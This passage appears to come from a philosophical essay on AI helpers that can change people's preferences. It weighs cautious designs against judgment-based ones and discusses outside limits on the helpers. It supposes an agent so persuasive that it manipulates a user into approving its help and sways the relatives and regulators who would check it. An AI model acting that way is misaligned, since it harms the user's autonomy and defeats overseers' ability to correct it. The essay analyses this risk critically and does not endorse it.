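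Designers would still have to choose between a cautious system that acts only when its help is unambiguously good, and so may do very little, and a system that relies on their judgment about which kinds of influence are acceptable, which may be wrong. If a system could do nothing unambiguously good, Carroll and colleagues think designers should ask whether to build it at all.

Experience with human helpers probably doesn't tell us much about a helper far more persuasive than the person it helps. Ann's friend has limited influence over her. If the friend pushes too hard, Ann can get annoyed or ask someone else, and the friend learns what she finds acceptable. An agent that could persuade Ann of almost anything might never get that correction, since it could also persuade her that its help had been acceptable. The comparison with elections is weak for the same reason Bob's case differed from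 a vote.

The best reply is that people already depend on helpers who have great power over them. Parents shape many of their children's values without a theory of changing selves to guide them, but we can still recognise some ways of raising a child as manipulative. Laws and professional rules also limit what teachers and therapists may do. Designers could limit an agent in similar ways, and even crude limits may help, as the cap on message length and speed did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

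These limits work best when someone outside the helper's influence can enforce them. A child's relatives and teachers can object to how a parent behaves because that parent didn't form their opinions. Ann's relatives could do the same if the agent advised only Ann. If it also advised her relatives and the officials who regulate it, their approval would be much weaker evidence that its influence was acceptable.
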